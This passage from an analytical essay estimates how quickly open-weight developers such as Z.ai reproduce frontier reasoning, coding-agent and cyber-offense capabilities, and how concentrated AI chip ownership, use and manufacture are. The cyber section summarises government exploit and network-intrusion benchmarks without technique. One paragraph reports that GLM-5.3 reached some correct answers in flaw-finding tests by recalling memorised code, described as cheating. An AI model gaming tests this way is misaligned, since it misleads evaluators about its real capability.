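The rules can give very different results. Suppose a leader scores 83% on a mathematics test and 52% on a science test, and a follower scores 81% and 41%. With thresholds every five points, the follower has matched the leader at 80% in mathematics and at 40% in science, and the analyst records a lag for both. But the follower's average is 61% and the leader's is 67.5%, so by the composite rule the follower hasn't matched the leader yet and the lag is still growing.

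The measured lag also depends on which OpenAI release starts the count. SemiAnalysis describes the model to beat as o1, but 8.5 months before R1-0528 is September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. The full o1 came out in December, and counting from then would give a lag of less than six months. The choice of starting point changes the answer by nearly three months, compared with about four for the choice between R1 and R1-0528.

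Both figures are valid, because the threshold count measures when the first useful part of a capability escapes the leader's control, while the composite measures when a rival could replace the leader. A still stricter measure would be when people started to rely on the follower. SemiAnalysis claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, but by that measure the reproduction took much longer than 8.5 months.

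### Coding agents

A coding agent is a model that works on software over many steps, reading files, running commands and correcting its own mistakes. SemiAnalysis dates the arrival of reliable agents to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Its composite score for this period combines four benchmarks covering software engineering, web research and other office work. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on that score after 4.8 months.

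The lag is longer if measured from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 came out a few weeks after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same four benchmarks, and no open model passed it until GLM-5.2 did six months later. SemiAnalysis starts from Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. That choice is reasonable, but the 4.8 months measure how long a follower took to match a benchmark score that didn't capture the reliability that made Opus 4.5 important.

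The same problem affects newer models. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, yet the firm's staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around the model and partly to the limits of public benchmarks, which developers can train towards.

CAISI doesn't publish its PortBench test, so developers can't train towards it as easily. The model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and CAISI then runs hidden checks on the result. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. It also scored significantly below Opus 4.6, which was already four months old. These results fit SemiAnalysis's figure of six months, but not Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability.

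Its successor, GLM-5.3, looks closer. According to KrASIA, a news outlet that covers Asian technology companies, GLM-5.3 came second on FrontierSWE, an independent test built from difficult software projects. Its average rank was 4.50, compared with 2.88 for Fable 5, which came first.

SemiAnalysis goes further and claims that catching up takes half as long in each period as in the one before. The 8.5 months for reasoning and 4.8 for agents would imply about 17 months for the early chatbots. In that period, Llama 2 started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models didn't close the gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The claim rests on only three data points, and the analysts chose the periods, the leading models and the benchmarks already knowing the outcomes. The direction is probably right, but I wouldn't extrapolate it to predict two months for the next period.

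All these times run from one public release to another. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this flatters followers. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, he estimated that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If the leader holds a model for d_l months and the follower for d_f, the time between the two models' existence is

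R + d_l − d_f.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. If Opus 4.5 had a similar delay, the time to reproduce its capabilities would be about 8.5 months from the end of training, rather than 4.8 months from release. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it, so such delays aren't new and can't explain why reproduction times have fallen.

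### Cyber capability

Government testers have measured cyber capability more carefully than reasoning or coding. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and uses two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill. A technically educated person with little security experience could do 18 of them, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 need a practitioner with several years' experience, and eight need an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task, and AISI averaged the success rates. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

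An average over 70 tasks could hide a weakness on the hardest ones, because 43 are at apprentice level or below. AISI checked each of the four difficulty levels and found that GLM-5.2 kept pace at all of them. But the hardest level has only eight tasks, so only a large difference would show up there.

The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A model has to complete a chain of 32 steps by itself, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 also kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

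AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months combines the results of the two tests, so the range isn't a margin of error around a single estimate. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer network simulations, and because a model with adequate hacking skills may still stall if it plans poorly over long tasks. The simulated network also has no defenders.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The lag has therefore narrowed, but the newer figure is based on two models and the older results are unpublished. AISI adds that it did little to get the best performance out of the open models, which would make the lag look slightly longer than it is.

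AISI and CAISI jointly tested the next candidate, Kimi K3, in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* puts it ahead of GLM-5.2 and far behind the leading American models. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. At the highest level of severity, where the attacker can run any code on the target, Kimi K3 succeeded with none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models succeeded with 20 on average.

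On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leaders. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten attempts.

Kimi K3's single success counts as reproducing the capability if the rule for a match requires only one success, but not if it requires reliability. The difference may not matter to an attacker who can retry easily. If the true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. But that 65% is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

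Budget matters in the same way. A Lyptus Research study using 291 tasks, also reported by The Decoder, found open models about 5.7 months behind. When the researchers let GPT-5.3-Codex process ten million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Comparing models at equal numbers of tokens puts open models at a disadvantage, because they cost less per token. AISI estimated the cost of a full run on its simulated network at $85 for Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At equal spending, GLM-5.2 would get nearly two runs for each one by Opus 4.5.

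GLM-5.3 followed in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) uses a version of the ECI for cyber tasks and estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. CAISI tested the model in September and estimated that it was only about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

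| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag in cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Barry, Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Whether followers have reproduced the jump of April 2026

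In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Whether an open model has reproduced that jump depends on which figure for GLM-5.3 is right. If it is four months behind, as CAISI estimates, it roughly matches the closed models of April and has roughly reproduced the jump. If it is six to seven months behind, as Epoch estimates, it only matches the best closed models of January or February, which were still of the Opus 4.6 generation.

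AISI's July study can't show whether open models would repeat the jump, and AISI warned against using it to predict that. GLM-5.2 had not repeated it when CAISI tested the model. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. On a set of hacking puzzles, it scored 39.3%, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview and 70.5% for GPT-5.5.

The best evidence that GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, which made Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with comparable abilities "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports results from two benchmarks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference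 is well within chance. On the other, an internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued publicly that powerful cyber models need controlled access, so it has some incentive to find that an open model is dangerous. But a company doesn't usually gain by announcing that a rival has matched its product. Bias also would not easily explain why the older model, GLM-5.2, failed where the newer one sometimes succeeded.

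Z.ai's own results are even more favorable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public benchmark for finding known flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a harder and less public test of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that the model completed three scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Counting from then, reproduction took about eight months. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times notes that the tests weren't identical.

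Irregular also found a reason to discount some successes. When GLM-5.3 was tested on finding flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code, it drew on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. The memory sometimes gave it an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. Closed models do this too, but followers may benefit more, because a model trained later has had more time to absorb published discussion of the same flaws. If so, tests based on public software make reproduction times look too short.

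GLM-5.3 probably reproduced part of the April jump in about four months. The evidence is strongest for its ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack, and much weaker for its ability to carry out long attacks reliably. Epoch's broader index suggests that its overall cyber ability is still below that of Mythos Preview. The best closed models have also improved. The leading American models in the July tests averaged 76% on ExploitBench, nearly 20 points above Mythos Preview's score in CAISI's earlier report.

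### How followers catch up with less computing power

Followers do all this with far less money. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay covers whether a company at such a disadvantage can compensate by using its computing power more efficiently.

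What counts is an efficiency gain that the leader doesn't share. If C is a company's computing power and a is the follower's efficiency relative to the leader's, the ratio of their effective computing power is

E_follower / E_leader = (C_follower / C_leader) × a.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power must use it ten times as efficiently as the leader does (a = 10) to catch up. A new algorithm that both companies adopt does not change a.

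**Falling training cost** helps every follower, but too slowly to explain the observed times. By the formula given earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget arrives h × log₂(10), or about 3.3h, months later, where h is the number of months it takes for the cost of a given level of performance to halve. With the ImageNet halving time of six and a half months, the delay is almost 22 months. For cheaper training alone to bring it down to six months, costs would have to halve every 1.8 months. Language models may well improve faster than image classifiers did, and a company's total spending is only a rough guide to what it spends on one model, but other factors must also be helping followers catch up.

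The compute needed to train a model with a given capability can fall abruptly, as it did with reasoning. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses, with much less confidence, that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. The compute needed to run a model with a given capability falls too. An August 2025 analysis listed by Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year.

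Published methods and other leaked knowledge spare followers much of the work of discovery. Sometimes they only need to know that something can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several developers built reasoning models in much the same way within months of o1's release.

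Epoch AI doubts that copying closes much of a tenfold gap. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Z.ai and MiniMax also use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy what the leaders had learned. Leaders also read followers' papers, and DeepSeek publishes its methods and releases its weights, so OpenAI can learn from DeepSeek at least as easily as the reverse.

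**Movement of staff** has the same weakness, since researchers move in both directions. Some left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, but the leaders can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and still earn about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch's essay concludes that followers gain little advantage from either copying or their own inventions. Inventing may even favour the leaders, who can afford more experiments.

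**Distillation**, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the one mechanism that clearly favours followers, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. It needs little data. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Patchy evidence from Epoch suggests that distillation can make a follower several times more efficient. Olmo 3, for example, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of the method.

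Distillation works less well for smaller models. R1 scores 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scores 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 33.8%. On an easier mathematics test, the smallest model scores 83.9% against R1's 97.3%, so a follower that reports only that test would look much closer to R1 than it is.

If distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power shrinks to a little over threefold. Epoch similarly concludes that distillation probably narrows the gap by a factor of several without closing it, and that developers with a tenth of the computing power probably can't compete at the frontier. These developers can save much more, however, if they care about only a few capabilities, which is another reason one capability may spread sooner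 than an index suggests.

Lambert doesn't think distillation is the main explanation. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training, largely reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in practice environments and learns from the results. A follower can't copy those environments from a chatbot's answers but may be able to buy them. Interconnects passes on reports that American data companies now sell them to Chinese developers. Lambert also credits Z.ai's skill and its narrower focus, because GLM-5.3 handles only text and Z.ai serves fewer kinds of customers.

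Cyber capability is a partial test of the two views. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a follower can't collect many useful answers to them. The Decoder suggests that this is why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at hacking, and mentions an allegation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot distilled Fable. That explanation is plausible for Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 did much better a month later despite the same filters, after Z.ai had trained it on cyber tasks in controlled environments, as Axios reported. The filters therefore don't stop a follower that can build its own training, though they may delay one that relies on distillation.

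### What would fail if leaders closed access

Distillation would fail first, because the leaders could reserve their best models for themselves or for selected customers, and followers can't train on the outputs of a model they can't query. Followers could still distil older public models, but those would fall further behind the frontier every month.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much longer a follower would wait without distillation. If distillation is worth a factor of three, the follower's wait with it is h × log₂(3.3), or about 1.7h. Losing it almost doubles the wait, to 3.3h. If distillation is worth a factor of five, losing it more than triples the wait. These estimates assume that nothing else changes, and Lambert would say they exaggerate what distillation contributes.

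Followers would lose access to published methods more gradually, and to a large extent they already have, since leading developers stopped describing their models in detail years ago. Followers still reproduced reasoning knowing little more than that o1 existed. To prevent that, a leader would have to hide what its models can do as well as how they work, which is difficult for a company that sells them.

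Closing access to models wouldn't stop followers from hiring other developers' researchers, buying training environments from data companies, or benefiting from better chips and algorithms. Export controls can, however, limit which chips a Chinese developer may buy. A follower that relied on these sources would keep making progress, though probably more slowly.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, but Z.ai still came close to the model's ExploitBench result about four months later. This is weak evidence about what would happen if every leading developer closed access at once, because Z.ai could use other strong models in the meantime, including GPT-5.5.

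### Thresholds for reproduction times

If a distributed path is opening, at least two other developers should reproduce several important capabilities in a row, each in under six months. They should match the leaders' reliability as well as their best attempts, as measured by independent testers on tasks that the developers haven't seen. The evidence would be especially strong for a capability that the leaders had withheld or filtered, because reproducing it would show that a follower doesn't depend on their outputs.

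If others take more than twelve months to match a new capability, that would suggest the path is closing. For the jump of April 2026, the twelve months end in April 2027. If by then no open-weight model can complete AISI's simulated network about as often as the best closed models could in July 2026, GLM-5.3's result on ExploitBench will look like a narrow success. Longer reproduction times soon after leaders restrict access would be a further warning, because they would mean that followers had been relying on the leaders' outputs.

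Others currently take an estimated four to seven months to reproduce a new cyber capability, which is near the threshold for counting the distributed path as opening. These estimates mostly measure how long it takes to match a benchmark score. Defenders have the same period to adapt, known as the adaptation buffer, and whether they use it has to be measured separately.

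## Who owns and who uses the world's AI computing power

The second condition for a distributed path is that no small group controls the world's AI chips. A follower that knows how to reproduce a capability still needs chips to train the model and more chips to run it. News reports often give a single "share of compute", which may mean the share of chips that a company owns, uses or makes, or the share that a country hosts. These shares differ widely. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, while OpenAI owned almost none but probably used more than any other developer.

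### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

No company publishes a full list of its AI chips, so Epoch AI starts with the sellers. It estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have shipped, mainly from their revenue and reported prices. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. For N chips that can each perform v operations a second on 8-bit numbers,

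H100-equivalents = N × v / v_H100.

Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch then divides the chips among owners. It assigns Google and Amazon the chips they design for themselves, and it assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company sells to many customers, often through companies that assemble servers. Nvidia says roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, but the companies it counts in that group change from quarter to quarter. It sometimes includes Meta, which has no cloud business.

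Epoch AI fills in the detail with analysts' estimates for each company and checks them against capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that had still been true in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in a year when Meta was expanding quickly. Epoch thought this implausible and raised the figure to about 13%. It also allows for bulk discounts. If large buyers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys

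(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, that is 3% to 6% more.

Using this method, Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five are the hyperscalers, the companies that build data centres on the largest scale.

Earlier figures from Epoch were lower. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported on 10 April that the hyperscalers owned "more than 60%". On 15 April Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under unnamed owners. The error had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. Removing it raises the five companies' share by about three points, so part of any rise between a figure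 from before the correction and a later one is due to the correction.

The data have other limits. Epoch assigns ownership informally, and outside investors own part of some data centres that it credits to one company. It counts chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on. Its data are poorest on the owners it doesn't name, who hold roughly a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia chips and include some of the most relevant to a distributed path. Many are neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. Others are projects that governments in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore have championed, a category that brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

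H100-equivalents are a rough unit because they ignore memory and the connections between chips, which matter a lot when a model is running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A company with mostly new chips may therefore hold a larger share of the capacity to run agents than of H100-equivalents.

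### How concentrated ownership is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n².

A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring the shares gives the largest firms most of the weight.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google at around 5 million H100-equivalents, about 25% of the world total. Suppose the other four hyperscalers split the remaining 46% equally, at 11.5% each. The five then contribute

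25² + 4 × 11.5² ≈ 1,150 points.

The real split is less even, and Epoch's other figures allow a rough reconstruction. Meta owned about 2.3 million of some 20 million H100-equivalents, which happens to be 11.5%. Oracle bought 7–8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025 and a smaller share before that, so it probably held about 5% of the world total. That leaves about 29.5% for Microsoft and Amazon together. If they held equal amounts, the sum is

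25² + 11.5² + 5² + 2 × 14.75² ≈ 1,220 points.

An uneven split between Microsoft and Amazon, such as 17% and 12.5%, would add only ten points. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, adds fewer than twenty points. Even if all Chinese owners counted as one company, the total would stay below about 1,300.

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, down from 2,500 in the previous guidelines. Ownership of AI chips is well below both thresholds, though its concentration seems to be rising. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies that Google's share was about 20% at the start of that year. Its contribution to the index would then have risen from about 400 points to 625 in twelve months. Epoch AI also notes that Google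 designed most of its chips itself, so Nvidia would have less leverage over it than over any other hyperscaler.

The antitrust thresholds shouldn't carry much weight here. Agencies use them to judge whether a merger is likely to harm competition. They are a poor guide to whether an owner would refuse to serve a rival AI developer, either by its own choice or on a government's orders. All five hyperscalers are American, so the US government may be able to direct them almost as if they were a single owner.

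### Who uses the chips

Most owners of AI chips rent out part of their stock, and most of the best-known developers rent the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get only part of the hardware their parent companies own.

The evidence for estimating use differs by developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its estimate for OpenAI on the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025. It assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling and calculates how many of those chips that much power could run. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, gives nearly the same result. The main figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Epoch widened the margin of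 error because OpenAI, as a rival, has reasons to skew the number.

Google DeepMind is mostly informed guesswork. Epoch estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents running. Google says that about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other, so DeepMind's use is

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million.

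Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the results for five developers. The last two columns below are based on a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, Epoch's figure if chips take three months to go from sale to use.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% | 119 |
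| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.8% | 15 |

Together the five used about 38% of the world's operating AI chips, and they contribute about 325 points to the index, roughly a quarter of what the five largest owners contribute to the index for owners. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had similarly concluded that the top five developers probably had less than half of the operating total. It put OpenAI at 10–15% of that total and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at under 4 million H100-equivalents. The chips the top five don't use run other companies' models, open-weight models, and systems that have little to do with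 frontier AI, such as those that choose adverts and videos.

The result depends on several assumptions. If chips take six months to go into use, the operating total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to 51%. This overstates the effect, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. Epoch leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add up to 25% to OpenAI's figure. If Google and Meta each count as a single user, including their advertising, the five contribute about 525 points instead of 325. Use still looks much less concentrated than ownership under any of these assumptions, though nobody has a good breakdown of the remaining users. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) don't yet cover the leading Chinese developers.

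### How ownership and use can move in opposite directions

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. The deal did not change the ownership index. Moving Colossus 1's 280,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the end-of-2025 figures raises the index for use by about 19 points, because the capacity goes from a smaller developer to a larger one.

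Anthropic's plan to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips, instead of only renting them, could push the two measures apart. Suppose it had taken over a million H100-equivalents of Google's stock at the end of 2025 and kept using the same machines as before. Google's share of ownership would have fallen from 25% to 20%, and Anthropic's would have risen from almost nothing to 5%. The ownership index drops by

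25² − (20² + 5²) = 200 points.

A leading developer would have secured its supply permanently and nobody else would have gained any chips, yet ownership figures alone would show a clear move towards dispersal. If Anthropic also rented more from others that year, ownership would become more dispersed while use became more concentrated. Conversely, if a hyperscaler keeps buying more chips and renting them to hundreds of small developers, ownership becomes more concentrated and use becomes less so.

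Who uses the chips is a better measure of how distributed AI development is now than who owns them. A developer can train a competitive model on rented chips, but it can't use chips that somebody else is using, even if it owns them. Ownership would matter more in a dispute, because the owner decides who gets the chips when a contract ends or a government intervenes.

### The leading developers' growing share

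What happens to the leaders' share depends on how fast their computing power grows compared with the world's. If the leaders multiply theirs by g_l each year, the world multiplies its stock by g_w, and the leaders start with a share s₀, then after t years they have

s(t) = s₀ × (g_l / g_w)^t.

Epoch's May essay considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration, but it is close to what happened in 2025. Epoch's spending-based method puts OpenAI at 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power grew almost fourfold by this method, while the world's total tripled. The power-based method gives a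 lower starting estimate for OpenAI, so the combined growth is almost fivefold.

All five developers in the table also gained share. Their combined use went from about 22% of all chips sold at the end of 2024 to 31% at the end of 2025. Using chips sold as the base avoids guessing how many were running. The 2024 figure is weak because Epoch's 90% interval for DeepMind that year runs from 214,000 to 775,000. If the true 2024 values for DeepMind and Meta were both near the top of their ranges, the combined share didn't rise at all, though a rise is still most likely.

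The figures for 2026 are partial. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If 2026 followed that trend, the world's stock would reach roughly 53 million H100-equivalents by December. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic reportedly planned to spend nearly as much in one quarter as in the whole of 2025. If both developers end the year with three to four times the computing power they started with, they will use 17–22% of all chips sold, up from 15% a year earlier.

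Once the leaders use most of the chips, their computing power can't grow faster than chip production. Epoch argues that keeping up fourfold growth from there would mean more than doubling the world's AI capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Frontier progress might then slow, but this would help followers little because the leaders would already have bought most of the chips.

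### Which countries host the chips

Classifying chips by their owner's nationality is also ambiguous, because a company can keep its chips abroad. In its April account of chip owners, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That estimate excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent overseas. In a separate study of smuggling, Epoch's median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

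Location data come from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes. The earlier *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about 75% and China at 15%, but it counted only the large machines in its own dataset, so the difference isn't good evidence that China's share has fallen. China's largest sites appear to be much smaller than America's; Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States.

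Squaring and adding the host countries' shares gives at least 72² + 10² ≈ 5,300 points, more than four times the figure for owners. A path that depends on comparable capability among several states therefore looks considerably narrower than one that depends on it among several companies. Z.ai's record on reproduction times suggests that efficient developers can make up part of the difference in computing power, but they can't easily do so when they need to run a model for millions of users.

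### Who makes them

Concentration is also high among chip designers. Voronoi's *Ranked* shows that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total it counted. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these shares is about 4,800.

Google is probably not breaking Nvidia's hold on the AI chip market. Epoch reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom, which helps produce them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But shipments were 976,000 about nine months earlier, so over that longer period they grew about as fast as world shipments, which have been doubling about every nine months. If the rest of the market stayed on trend, Google's share in the third quarter was about 22%, the same as at the end of 2025.

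Fabrication is even more concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the main processors for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Those four designers account for about 97% of Voronoi's total, which puts the index for fabrication above 9,000. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the tightest constraints in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make.

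| Question | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the chips (five leading developers, end of 2025) | OpenAI, 11% | about 325 |
| Who owns them (five hyperscalers, end of 2025) | Google, 25% | about 1,220 |
| Who designs them (shipments, late 2025) | Nvidia, 66% | about 4,800 |
| Where they are (since 2022) | United States, 72% | about 5,300 |
| Who fabricates the processors (shipments, late 2025) | TSMC, about 97% | above 9,000 |

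Chip designers and factories can't switch off machines that are already running, as an owner can, but they can decide who gets the next ones. Because the world's stock of AI computing power more than doubles each year, a developer that lost access to new chips would fall far behind within two years. A war or blockade around Taiwan would hurt nearly everyone, but not equally. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

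### Whether renting keeps the path open

The optimistic view is that concentrated ownership does little harm as long as owners compete to rent out their chips, and there is good evidence that they do. OpenAI, which once depended on Microsoft, now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic, one of the closest rivals of its own laboratory, DeepMind. SpaceX has its own AI laboratory and still rents chips to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, a start-up that pays it $150 million a month. Oracle's customers include the Chinese company ByteDance. Idle chips lose their owners a great deal of money, and capital spending already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so they can hardly afford to turn away a rival's business.

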